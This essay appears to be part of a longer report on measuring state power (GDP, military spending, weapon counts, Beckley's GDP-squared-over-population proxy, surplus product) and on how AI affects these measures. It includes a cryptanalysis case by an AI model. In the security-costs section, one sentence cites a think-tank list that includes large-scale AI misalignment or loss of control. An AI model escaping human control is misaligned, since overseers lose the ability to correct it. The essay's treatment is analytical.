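Some AI researchers have used economic growth to define how far or how fast AI has advanced. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy's growth accelerate tenfold. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow transition as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The reasoning behind such definitions is sensible. AI that can plan a military campaign can probably also plan a supply chain, and companies will pay for that. A state that hoards its best models gives up the revenue that would have bought the next generation of chips. On this view, if AI transformed an economy, the change would have to appear in output.

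Economic models give the reply some support. Pruet and colleagues cite one by Epoch AI in which productivity gains arrive before AI can do every task. In that model, world productivity doubles in three years, but this result depends on the assumption that AI able to do all human work needs only 2,500 times more training compute than the largest models had used.

Recent US growth is partly consistent with the reply. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that annualised growth rose from 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. The revised estimate reflected the AI build-out and software as well as consumer spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gives an initial estimate that investment in computers and related equipment grew 37.4%, and adds that data centres had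 displaced home building.

AI is clearly visible in GDP, but mostly as construction and equipment. The imports are visible too. Niu (2026) reported for the Chinese news service Cailian Press, in *US Third-Quarter GDP Growth Revised Sharply Up to 4.3%*, that net exports took 3.21 percentage points off third-quarter growth. He connects this with chips from Asia and servers assembled there and in Mexico.

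One quarter is also weak evidence. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the next quarter. BEA will publish its third estimate for the summer on 23 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). Later revisions can be large enough to matter. When Carpinelli and colleagues wrote, official figures showed the US economy shrinking at a rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025, but current figures show it growing by 0.1%.

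Productivity would be a better test, because building data centres can raise GDP for a while even if nobody makes good use of them. But in January 2026 Carpinelli and colleagues judged that the effects of AI adoption on productivity were still too new to assess reliably. Improvement in the models is much easier to see. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes models going in one year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that had escaped years of expert review.

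This fits Kokotajlo's argument that capability can rise steeply before the economy responds, but it is weak support while AI's effect on productivity remains unknown. It does not refute the reply either, because the reply is about economies that AI has already transformed, and the American economy is not yet one of them. Both sides could be right, since GDP may be a good guide to AI's importance in the long run but a poor one while a lead is opening up.

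GDP shares could take many years to reflect an advantage in AI. If AI added a percentage point to the annual growth of a state that began with a quarter of world output, the state's share would rise to about 27% after ten years. An analyst comparing GDP shares would see a modest change, even though the state's AI might have improved enormously over that decade.

### Military spending and private AI

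Kitchen calls military spending "a measure of input not output", and adds that focusing on the current year leaves out the weapons a state bought earlier. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error in the spending data threaten the validity of existing research. They use a statistical model to fill the gaps from many overlapping sources.

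For AI, the larger difficulty is that private companies do most of the spending. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal non-defence spending on AI research in fiscal year 2025 with over $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. CINC's military expenditure component leaves out that private money because it isn't in the defence budget.

Pruet and colleagues suggest that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country, a comparison Segal quotes with approval. They work for a company that benefits from seeming important to national security, so the comparison needs checking.

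For most countries the claim is easy to meet. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development, over seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put together. The others therefore spent about $11 billion at most between them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $75 billion in 2025, most of it on servers and data centres. (China and Russia are not OECD members, so the figures say nothing about them.)

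Private AI spending is certainly on the scale of a great power's military research, but it may or may not be larger than America's. The Pentagon spent about $140 billion on research, development, testing and evaluation in 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues cite forecasts of $300–350 billion for AI-driven capital spending by large technology companies that year, which is more than double. But a good part of that money paid for serving customers, which is not much like military research. Between 40% and 47% of it would have to go on developing AI to match the Pentagon's figure, and the companies do not publish the split. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge this and call their comparison a rough estimate, which seems fair.

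Adding private AI spending to the defence budget would be a mistake, because the state may not be able to use what the companies build. Segal describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal argues that the Communist Party in China is firmly in command and can direct private firms towards state goals. If he is right, a dollar of private AI spending may add more to state power in China than in the United States.

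Armed forces must absorb AI as well as buy it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, and compared a force that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. A military budget records how much a country spends on the technology, but not how well its forces absorb it.

### A $100,000 attack

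A case from July 2026 illustrates how little money an important capability can involve. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, as the work of an international team. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. The designers meant HAWK to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

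Anthropic had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, look for weaknesses. One researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in the relevant branch of cryptography, supervised it. The model read the literature, ran experiments and found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs.

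The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million.

Set against a $140 billion research budget, $100,000 is less than one part in a million. A government that bought the same work would add $100,000 to its purchases, and no index would register it. Nor does the sum reveal anything about quality. Two states could each spend $100,000 on an AI search for flaws, and the one with the better model might break a cipher while the other got nothing. (The figure also leaves out the cost of training the model, which was surely far larger and which Anthropic, not a government, had paid.)

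But the case does not show that any state became more powerful. HAWK was not in use, so the attack exposed nobody's communications. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and the method does not work on the other candidates for the standard. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the result in July, so America's rivals could learn from it too. It shared advance copies with the US government, but receiving a paper falls far short of being able to order such an attack at will.

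The time people need to check results can also limit the advantage. In the same project, the model took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

The case shows that the kind of capability signals intelligence agencies prize can now cost less than a junior official's salary for a couple of years. If the target had been a deployed system, and a government had made the discovery and kept it secret, its rivals could not have learned of it from GDP or the defence budget.

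### Counting weapons instead

If spending is a poor guide to military strength, one could count equipment instead. The Military Equipment Index, which the Modern War Institute at West Point has described, is a weighted measure of each country's medium and heavy equipment. Its results differ sharply from budgets. In 2015, Russia had 4% of the world's military spending but 9.1% of its military capabilities on this index, while Saudi Arabia had over 5% of the spending but around 1% of the capabilities.

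The political scientist Mark Souva built a similar measure that goes back to 1865. In *Material military power*, Souva (2023) argues that the common measures focus on latent power and count weapon systems only indirectly. His measure is based mainly on armaments, including major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. This addresses one of Kitchen's complaints, because a ship counts for as long as a navy keeps it, not just in the year it was paid for. It also means that corruption and cost overruns do not raise a country's score.

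Better software in the same platforms would not change a count of those platforms. Suppose two air forces each have 500 identical fighters, of which 300 can fly on a typical day. One of them acquires AI that predicts which parts are about to fail, and it can now fly 400. It has a third more usable aircraft, but the count is still 500 for both states. The count would also stay the same if the software helped pilots find targets or let aircraft coordinate their attacks. An analyst could give newer types of aircraft more weight, using generations like those Clancy and Naugle describe, but a software update does not create a new type.

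A count of major weapons may also leave out the cheap drones that carry much military AI. Pruet and colleagues point to Ukraine, where unmanned systems combined with digital operations have cast doubt on how well large platforms survive. If that continues, a state that scrapped vulnerable ships and tanks could score lower in the count while becoming harder to beat.

There is still a good argument for Souva's approach. Software cannot sink a ship without something to carry the warhead, and a state with excellent AI and no missiles will lose to one with mediocre AI and thousands of them. When two states have very different arsenals, a weapon count is probably more useful than any information about their AI. It is least useful when the arsenals are similar, because software may well then determine which side wins.

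## Gross and net power

GDP, CINC and counts of weapons are all totals. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley objected that such gross indicators count what a population produces without subtracting what it consumes. A billion people grow a lot of food, but they also eat it, and a state can use abroad only what is left over.

Political scientists took the argument seriously. The article won the American Political Science Association's 2019 award for the best article on international security, according to the Belfer Center's *Awards and Reviews*. *International Security*, which published the article, also printed an exchange between Beckley and the scholar Caleb Pomeroy, titled *Correspondence* (Pomeroy and Beckley, 2019).

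### What a state cannot use abroad

Beckley subtracts production, welfare and security costs from the gross total.

Production costs are what a country uses up or damages while making things. Suppose a steelworks poisons a river and the government pays a firm to clean it. GDP includes both the steel and the cleaning, although the country has gained only the steel. Wear on the steelworks is a production cost too.

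Welfare costs are the resources used to keep the population alive, healthy and reasonably content. They include food, medical care, schools and pensions. Rice that a farming family grows and eats is part of GDP, but the government cannot use it to buy a warship.

Security costs are the resources a state spends on policing and protecting the country. A garrison that holds down a restless province may add to the state's measured military strength, but the state can't send it overseas without risking the loss of the province.

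Beckley applied the idea to China in his book *Unrivaled*, also from 2018. According to Layne in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, Beckley argued that China uses most of its output to prop up loss-making companies and to feed, police, protect and clean up after a fifth of humanity. China also has long borders and potential enemies close by, while the United States has weak neighbours and an ocean on either side.

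The ideal measure would be a balance sheet. Here is one for two invented states with the same GDP, in billions of dollars:

| | Poor state, 500 million people | Rich state, 25 million people |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Production costs | −200 | −150 |
| Welfare costs | −500 | −100 |
| Security costs | −100 | −30 |
| **Net resources** | **200** | **720** |

The two states have the same GDP, but the rich one has 3.6 times the net resources. It spends four times as much per person on welfare, but its total welfare spending is much lower because it has a twentieth of the people. If AI or another technology reduced what a state had to spend on itself without adding to output, a balance sheet like this would also show the gain.

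### Why Beckley multiplies

According to Reardon (2019) in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, Beckley acknowledges that filling in this balance sheet would require a huge amount of data, and that no existing data set covers enough countries and years. Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide what counts as a cost. A university, for example, could be a welfare cost or an investment in the next generation of weapons engineers.

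Beckley therefore falls back on a proxy that needs only two familiar statistics. With *P* for population, it is

$$\text{GDP} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{P} = \frac{\text{GDP}^2}{P}$$

GDP represents the size of a state's resources. GDP per person roughly indicates how much of those resources is left after meeting the population's needs and how efficiently the state uses them. A country that is richer per person usually has more productive workers, better research institutions and more advanced technology, so it should get more military capability from each dollar.

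Beckley's argument is about subtraction, but his proxy doesn't subtract anything, and the two methods can give very different results. In the example above, the rich state has 20 times the poor state's income per person, so its score is 20 times as high, compared with 3.6 times on the balance sheet.

It is easy to see where the exaggeration comes from. Suppose the only cost is a fixed amount *c* per person, and *y* is GDP per person. The share of GDP left over is then

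$$1 - \frac{c}{y}$$

If subsistence (*c*) costs $1,000 per person, a country with an income of $2,000 per person has half its GDP left over. That share rises to 95% at $20,000 and 97.5% at $40,000. Doubling income from $20,000 to $40,000 hardly changes the share, but it doubles Beckley's proxy for any given GDP. Among rich countries, then, subsistence costs can't justify multiplying GDP by income per person. The multiplication makes sense only if a higher income makes each dollar more effective.

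### Britain and China

Nineteenth-century Britain and China illustrate what Beckley's proxy gets right. As Reardon recounts, GDP and CINC both make China look like a superpower at the time, ahead of Britain. Yet Britain humiliated China in the First Opium War (1839–1842) and the Second (1856–1860). Beckley's proxy puts Britain's power in 1870 at three times China's.

The economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates give much the same figure. In 1870 China had about 358 million people, who produced about $530 each in 1990 prices. Britain had about 31 million, who produced about $3,190 each. China's GDP was therefore nearly twice Britain's, at $190 billion to $100 billion. Multiplying each GDP by income per person puts Britain ahead by a factor of 3.2.

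China's security costs were also enormous. During the Second Opium War, its government was fighting the Taiping rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history, so it could hardly use its full strength against a foreign enemy.

The case is much better evidence that the proxy is right about which side was stronger than about how much stronger it was. Britain would presumably have won whether its true advantage was twofold or thirtyfold, so its victories don't show whether "three times" is right. They also depended on steamships and modern guns. Rich countries were more likely to have these, but income per person is only an indirect sign of them.

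Beckley's other cases are Germany and Russia before the First World War, Japan and China from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. The gross and net measures differed considerably in all of them, which makes them sensible choices, because a rivalry in which every measure favours the same side can't show which measure is better. Still, everyone already knew how these rivalries had ended, and so few cases can't rule out other explanations.

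Reardon nonetheless finds the case studies by far the most revealing part of the article. The Soviet case is the most instructive for a contest over technology. CINC showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States, while net indicators suggested a long Soviet decline. By Beckley's figures, the Soviet Union spent 2–3% of its GDP on military research and development but was at least a generation behind the United States in fifteen of the twenty most critical military technologies. A net measure that subtracted only the costs of food and policing would have missed this weakness, because the Soviet Union was getting too little for the money it had left.

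### Predicting who wins

Beckley also tested whether the side with more resources, according to each measure, had won in 54 wars and 276 militarized disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2010. A militarized dispute is a confrontation in which a state threatens, displays or uses force.

| Measure | Wars predicted correctly | Disputes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% (about 37 of 54) | 64% (about 177 of 276) |
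| CINC | 70% (about 38) | 64% (about 177) |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78% (about 42) | 70% (about 193) |

The proxy does best on both, but its eight-point lead over CINC on wars is a difference of only four wars.

The proxy's better record could be luck, because only the wars on which two measures disagree can help to choose between them, and there are few of these. In the best case for Beckley, the proxy and CINC disagreed on four wars and the proxy was right every time. If the two measures were equally good, one or the other would still be right on all four about one time in eight. Against GDP, the best case is five out of five, which would happen about one time in sixteen.

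The evidence is even weaker if the measures disagreed more often. For example, if the proxy and CINC disagreed on twelve wars and the proxy got eight right, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance nearly two times in five. So the war results favour Beckley but don't establish much by themselves.

The disputes are better evidence, because there are five times as many of them. The proxy leads by about 16 of the 276 disputes, which would be statistically significant on a standard test if the measures disagreed on fewer than about 60. But the test assumes that the disputes are independent, and they aren't, because the same rivals confront each other repeatedly. Reardon reports that disputes involving China and Russia make up a large share of the cases in which net indicators do better. The 16 extra successes may therefore be much weaker evidence than 16 successes involving 16 different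 pairs of countries.

Draws probably explain much of the gap between the 64% for CINC and Carroll and Kenkel's finding that the capability ratio barely beats random guessing. Most militarized disputes end without a clear winner. Carroll and Kenkel tried to predict those stalemates too, and a rule that the stronger side wins gets every one of them wrong.

Beckley's third test used 24 existing studies that included a measure of power in their statistical models. He swapped in his proxy and checked whether the models fitted the data better. The proxy beat CINC in 17 of the 24, but it beat GDP in only 11.

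If the proxy and CINC were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 7 would occur about one time in sixteen, which is moderate evidence that the proxy is better. The proxy's 11 out of 24 against GDP is no evidence that it is better than GDP. A closer fit also shows only that a measure helps to explain whatever the original study examined, which may not be who prevails.

Overall, the tests give net indicators a fairly consistent but modest advantage over CINC. Their advantage over GDP depends on a few wars, a set of disputes in which two countries feature heavily, and the case studies. Beckley called gross indicators "logically unsound" and "empirically unreliable", but Reardon thinks Beckley may have overstated his case. Gross indicators get 64% of disputes right, which would be odd if they were as bad as Beckley said.

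### Large and poor countries

Reardon's suggested answer to that puzzle is that the choice between gross and net mostly matters for countries that are large but relatively poor. The algebra supports this. For two states, the ratio of their scores on the proxy is the ratio of their GDPs times the ratio of their incomes per person. A state with twice its rival's GDP therefore ranks higher unless the rival is more than twice as rich per person. Most pairs of states don't meet that condition, so GDP and the proxy usually rank the same state higher.

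If so, scholars have less to redo than Beckley's criticism implies. The two measures might give much the same results in a study of disputes between European states, but they could give very different results in a study of the balance of power between the United States and China, which is the balance most people now care about.

The proxy is also most open to challenge in this case. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, objected that it is just as easy to imagine a low income per person helping a state, since it makes armed forces cheaper to develop, build and field. The contributor added that China's middle class numbered roughly 250 million people when the population of the United States was about 307 million. On this view, hundreds of millions of poorer people might cause China many problems without making its missiles any worse.

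The objection about averages is strong. Consider a hypothetical country with a rich coast, where 250 million people produce $30,000 each, and a poor interior, where 750 million produce $3,000 each. Its GDP is $9.75 trillion, or $9,750 per person. If the interior seceded, the remaining country would produce 23% less than the undivided one, but its score on Beckley's proxy would be about 2.4 times as high.

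The state would gain by this only if people in the interior cost it more than the $3,000 each that they produce. That could happen if the region were in constant revolt, but it isn't true of poor regions in general. The proxy counts poor people as a burden even when they contribute more than they consume.

The argument about cheap labour is weaker. Low wages help a state pay soldiers and build simple ships, but the Soviet record suggests that they help much less when the bottleneck is an engine or a sensor that only a few firms in the world can make.

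Other reviewers asked what else should be counted. Layne reports that Emma Ashford praised Beckley for making scholars think about costs, but thought that his framework had flaws and limits. Mauro Gilli felt that Beckley had left out intangible American strengths, such as the rule of law and a culture that supports innovation, which would have widened the gap with China. Someone else could as easily add intangible American weaknesses, such as the partisan gridlock and political tribalism that Beckley worries about in his own book. Neither has an agreed value.

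Multiplying also magnifies errors in the data. Because the proxy squares GDP, an estimate that is 20% too high makes the score 44% too high. This matters for the nineteenth century, whose GDP figures are all reconstructions that scholars are still revising. *New Estimates of Over 500 Years of Historic GDP and Population Data* (Fariss, Anders and colleagues, 2022) provides more recent estimates.

How GDP is measured still matters today. China's GDP is about 65% of America's at market exchange rates, but about a third larger than America's at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. China has about 4.1 times as many people, so its score on Beckley's proxy is 10% of America's at market rates and 43% at purchasing power parity. Market rates are probably the better guide to what a state can buy abroad, and purchasing power parity to what it can pay its own soldiers and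 shipbuilders. A great power needs to do both, so the range of scores remains wide. Kitchen (2026) warns that quantitative rankings can give "false confidence", and a single figure from this formula could easily do so.

### How far behind a great power can be

Even an exact ratio would not show how large a gap has to be before the weaker state stops being a serious rival. The best evidence on this comes from Lind's list of past great powers. She finds that GDP multiplied by GDP per person is a sound marker, although GDP per person alone fails her test.

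This result gives Beckley some support, though less than it may appear. The product contains GDP, which passes the same test by itself. Multiplying a good marker by a mediocre one can still produce a good marker, so the result doesn't show that including the second factor improves on GDP alone.

Lind finds that the typical great power had 17–45% of the leading state's GDP, but only 8–28% of its score on the product. These countries still competed vigorously with the leader and with one another. She concludes that debates about whether China will catch up with the United States use the wrong benchmark, because a challenger can compete without coming close to parity.

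Soviet GDP peaked at 44% of the American level, and in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had 18% more people than the United States. Squaring the GDP share and dividing by 1.18 gives a Soviet score of about 16% of the American one. An analyst who used that score to judge how much the United States had to fear would have badly underrated the rivalry.

China's 10% at market exchange rates is also within Lind's range, near the bottom, and its 43% at purchasing power parity is well above the range. By either measure, China meets the threshold that past great powers met.

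Two scholars can accept the same formula and disagree about the world it describes. As Layne recounts, Beckley concluded that the United States would remain the only superpower for many decades. Lind, writing six years later, finds that China is already a superpower and that the world has two. The different dates may explain some of this disagreement, but much of it arises because the two scholars ask different questions. Beckley tests which side is likely to prevail, while Lind asks which states are strong enough to sustain a contest, and a state can easily be strong enough to compete but still likely to lose.

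Any index is therefore of limited use to a government. If a rival scores 10%, the government might reasonably be confident about the eventual result of a long contest, but it could not safely ignore the rival, which could do enormous damage along the way.

### Subtracting subsistence directly

Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, do the subtraction that Beckley's proxy only imitates. They divide GDP into subsistence income, which covers the population's basic needs, and surplus income, which a state could spend on arms or on anything else. The surplus is their measure, Surplus Domestic Product (SDP). If *s* is the cost of one person's subsistence, then

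$$\text{SDP} = \text{GDP} - sP$$

This avoids the oddity of the rich coast and the poor interior. If subsistence costs $1,000 a year, each person in the interior adds $2,000 to the country's surplus, so losing the interior makes the country weaker.

The method's results depend heavily on the choice of *s*, which is difficult to set. In Maddison's figures for 1870, Britain's surplus was only 1.1 times China's if subsistence cost $300 a year, 1.9 times at $400, and nearly 8 times at $500. China's income of $530 was close to subsistence, so a small increase in *s* removes most of its surplus. Some governments also take resources that their people need for subsistence. Reardon mentions North Korea as a state more willing than most to deprive its population for the sake of its military, although he adds that beyond some point this endangers the regime's stability.

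In their validation exercises, Anders and colleagues found that SDP captured the distribution of power resources better than GDP did. They also tested the theory that this distribution shapes states' decisions to arm, and found strong support for it in models that used SDP but mixed support in models that used GDP.

The second result is encouraging, but it supports SDP only if the theory is true. A better measure of resources should make a true theory fit better, as SDP does, but a measure that makes a false theory look true is a worse one. The result also concerns how much states arm rather than whether they get their way.

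SDP is also narrower than Beckley's ideal measure. It subtracts subsistence but not the cost of garrisons, police and polluted rivers, and it does not adjust for efficiency. This may not matter much for poor countries, because subsistence is such a large part of the total.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for the richest rivals. Suppose again that subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year. At market exchange rates, China now produces more than $14,000 per person and the United States more than $90,000, so subsistence takes about 7% of China's GDP and 1% of America's. China's SDP is then about 61% of America's, close to the 65% ratio for GDP. Beckley's proxy, calculated from the same data, gives 10%.

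Almost all of the gap between 61% and 10% therefore comes from the assumption that a dollar buys more power in a richer country. That may well be true of fighter engines and submarines, but Beckley's tests can't show whether the effect is that large, because they only check which side won.

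## How AI changes the costs that net power subtracts

If a dollar buys more power in a richer country, a technology that makes a country richer should help it twice: the country has more dollars, and each one buys more. Beckley's proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, works exactly like this. Suppose AI multiplies a state's GDP by *k* while its population *P* stays the same. Its score becomes

$$\frac{(k \times \text{GDP})^2}{P} = k^2 \times \frac{\text{GDP}^2}{P}$$

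Doubling GDP therefore quadruples the score, and a 10% rise in GDP raises it by 21%. If AI makes the state stronger in a way GDP doesn't measure, *k* is 1 and the score doesn't change.

### Two economies of equal size

If two states each produce $30 trillion a year, and the smaller has 300 million people and the larger 1.4 billion, income per person is $100,000 in the smaller state and about $21,400 in the larger. The table gives the smaller state's score divided by the larger state's. It includes the Surplus Domestic Product (SDP) of Anders and colleagues, with subsistence again set at $1,000 per person.

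| Measure | Before AI | AI doubles the smaller state's GDP | AI doubles the larger state's GDP | AI gives either state strength that GDP misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SDP | 1.04 | 2.1 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 4.7 | 18.7 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

On the proxy, an AI boom in the smaller state greatly widens its already large lead, while the same boom in the larger state nearly eliminates that lead. The larger state catches up once its GDP has grown by a factor of 2.16, the square root of 4.67. The last column does not change, because all three measures start from GDP.

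Whether AI growth should count twice depends on where it comes from. If AI spreads through shipyards, laboratories and military staffs, each dollar of defence spending will probably buy more. But income from a few data centres that sell services abroad might be more like oil revenue. Saudi Arabia, for example, has far less military equipment than one would expect from its budget.

Squaring GDP also magnifies whatever it leaves out, and Epoch AI finds that US GDP leaves out most of the value added by the chip designer Nvidia. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres alone has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because America imports most of the equipment. That would raise America's score by about 0.6%, not counting any productivity gains.

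### Production costs

GDP already subtracts some of the cost of running AI. When an AI company sells its services, the electricity and cooling it buys are intermediate inputs, so they don't count twice. But GDP does not subtract the wear on the chips. Net domestic product (NDP) does:

$$\text{NDP} = \text{GDP} - \text{depreciation}$$

Depreciation is the value that buildings, machines and software lose in a year through wear and obsolescence. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts gives NDP more prominence. The UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) recommended treating growth in NDP as the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, alongside growth in GDP. (The new definition of NDP also subtracts the depletion of natural resources.)

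Chips widen the gap between GDP and net domestic product (NDP) because they lose value fast. Steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years, according to an analysis that Fortune (2026) reports, whereas the big cloud companies write off AI hardware over five or six. Suppose one state has $1 trillion of railways that last 40 years and another has $1 trillion of chips that last five. If both lose value evenly, the railways depreciate by $25 billion a year and the chips by $200 billion. A state that makes its own chips and spends $200 billion a year replacing old ones adds $200 billion to its GDP and nothing to its NDP.

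Even so, chips can add to a country's net output. The $4.5 million rack of chips that Carpinelli and colleagues priced loses $0.9 million in value a year over a five-year life. After that loss and the running costs, its rent adds between $5.5 million and $9.0 million a year to NDP, if final users pay that rent.

If a government buys the same rack for its own use, no one pays rent, so statisticians value the service at cost. Under the old rules, that cost included depreciation but no return on capital, so the rack itself added $0.9 million a year to GDP and nothing to NDP. The 2025 revision adds a return on capital, which at 5% would be about $0.2 million a year.

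Nobody is sure how long AI chips last. They rarely break, but they lose market value much sooner. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster that replaced fewer than 1% of its chips a year. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 the second-hand price of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, had fallen 84.2% from its launch price, or roughly 27% a year. The price of the older V100 had fallen 99.4%, or roughly 48% a year.

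Rental prices are a less consistent guide. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reported that rents for Nvidia's H100 had fallen 70% from their peak, but a few months later SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a market so tight that demand stayed high even for older chips. Companies also disagree about how long servers last. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, while Meta lengthened its assumption to 5.5 years, according to filings that the research firm Hudson Labs collected. Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) cites the investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest technology firms will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) is not persuaded that the firms' assumptions are unreasonable.

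The dispute over how long chips last matters a lot to investors but, for now, much less to anyone comparing states. A $1 trillion stock of chips costs $125 billion a year if the chips last eight years and $333 billion if they last three. The difference is about 0.7% of a $30 trillion economy, and would be 7% if the stock were ten times as large. Total US depreciation rose only from 15.0% of GDP in 1980 to 16.4% in 2025, by the figures in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Growing gap in U.S. output measures reveals rising cost* (2026). But BEA's *Real Consumption of Fixed Capital* (2026) shows its real annual growth rate rising to 3.9% at the end of 2025, from 3.0% a year earlier.

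Whether a fall in a chip's price means a loss of strength depends on how the chip is used. Rajgopal points out that a chip can be economically obsolete and still run. A V100 that sells for $60 does the same calculations as it did when new, so a ministry can still use it to plan supply convoys as well as before. But if the ministry uses it to attack a rival's networks, it may have lost a great deal of strength if the rival has since bought better chips.

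*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this effect for competing firms. The yearly rate at which firm *i*'s AI capital loses value is

$$\delta_i = \delta_0 + \delta_1 g + \delta_2 \max(0, \text{Gap}_i)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is ordinary wear, *g* is how fast the technological frontier advances, and the gap is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the firm's. Suppose $\delta_0$ and *g* are each 10% a year and $\delta_2$ is 0.2. A firm level with the leader then loses 20% a year, and a firm with half the leader's capability loses 34%. If the model also fits rival states, a state that falls behind loses more than its accounts record, because statisticians generally write down assets of the same type on the same schedule.

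AI could also cut production costs elsewhere in the economy. If better maintenance made $10 trillion of machinery last 11 years instead of ten, annual depreciation would fall by about $90 billion, enough to offset the annual depreciation on $450 billion of chips. NDP would reflect this only after statisticians updated their assumptions about how long machinery lasts, and GDP might fall for a while because firms would buy fewer replacements. GDP very likely overstates the spare resources of a state that has spent heavily on chips, but it is much less certain whether savings elsewhere outweigh the overstatement.

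### Welfare costs

An AI system needs electricity and repairs, but no schooling, medical care or pension. If AI lets a state produce more without more people, the extra output doesn't add to the cost of supporting the population, so a formula that divides by population correctly leaves AI systems out of the population count.

Most of what a country spends on supporting people who lose their jobs to AI replaces consumption that their wages used to pay for. Suppose 10 million workers each produced $100,000 a year and AI takes over all their work. The country still produces the same $1 trillion, and the 10 million people consume about as much as before. If the state pays each of them $30,000 a year, $300 billion passes through its budget, but most of that is a transfer rather than a new use of resources. The state gains if these people move to other work, such as building ships, and loses if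 it has to give them more than they used to consume to keep them content.

The proxy also gives workers, babies and pensioners equal weight. If a population shrinks by 10% while AI holds GDP steady, the state's score rises by 11%, even if most of the remaining people have retired. *Population, Power, and Security* describes a rapidly ageing China with uneven social services and a United States with rising dependency ratios, so both countries have growing costs that a headcount would not measure.

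Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Transition*, modelled how ageing and AI might combine over this century. Under the UN's 2024 population projections, payroll taxes for old-age benefits are far higher than under its 2017 projections, and in 2100 China has 14.9% of world GDP and the United States 14.4%. With transformative AI, the shares are 16.9% and 25.3%. If populations are the same in both scenarios, transformative AI multiplies America's score on Beckley's proxy, relative to China's, by 2.4. Forecasts for 2100 are too uncertain to rely on heavily, and in this model ending immigration would alone cut the American share from 14.4% to 9.2%.

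The proxy overstates the gain from AI if governments spend the new income on displaced or elderly people, and understates it if AI makes caring for them cheaper. Which effect is larger will depend on politics as much as on technology.

### Security costs

Suppose a government pays two million people $20,000 a year each to watch its own population, and AI lets it dismiss half of them. This frees $20 billion a year and a million people. But statisticians value government services at cost, so GDP falls by $20 billion until the dismissed staff find other work. If the state then hires them all back to guard its data centres, GDP recovers, but the state loses the money and people it had freed. Both times, GDP and the proxy move in the opposite direction to the resources the state could use abroad.

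Cheaper surveillance helps countries with the highest security costs most. Beckley counted policing among the burdens that absorb much of China's output, so by making surveillance cheaper, AI could ease one of China's disadvantages without raising its score.

Developers also have to protect their model weights, the numbers that a training run produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A theft could destroy most of a state's lead without changing its files, chips or GDP, so both gross and net measures of its resources would stay the same. A state may also need protection from its own AI systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among five ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could affect the balance of power.

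A measure of net power that leaves out the cost of protecting AI models overstates the power of the state with the most valuable ones. If it also leaves out what AI saves on domestic policing, it understates the power of the state that polices its people most heavily. Governments publish little about either amount, so any estimate is guesswork.

### Population when software does cognitive work

Counting AI systems as people would raise a state's score on CINC but, for a given GDP, lower it on Beckley's proxy. Suppose the smaller state acquires 300 million digital workers and its GDP doubles to $60 trillion. Its score on the proxy quadruples if *P* stays at 300 million, but only doubles if *P* becomes 600 million. If the digital workers worked in secret and added nothing to recorded GDP, counting them would halve the score. It makes more sense to leave them out of *P* and subtract their upkeep,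 which is mostly chips and electricity, as a production cost.

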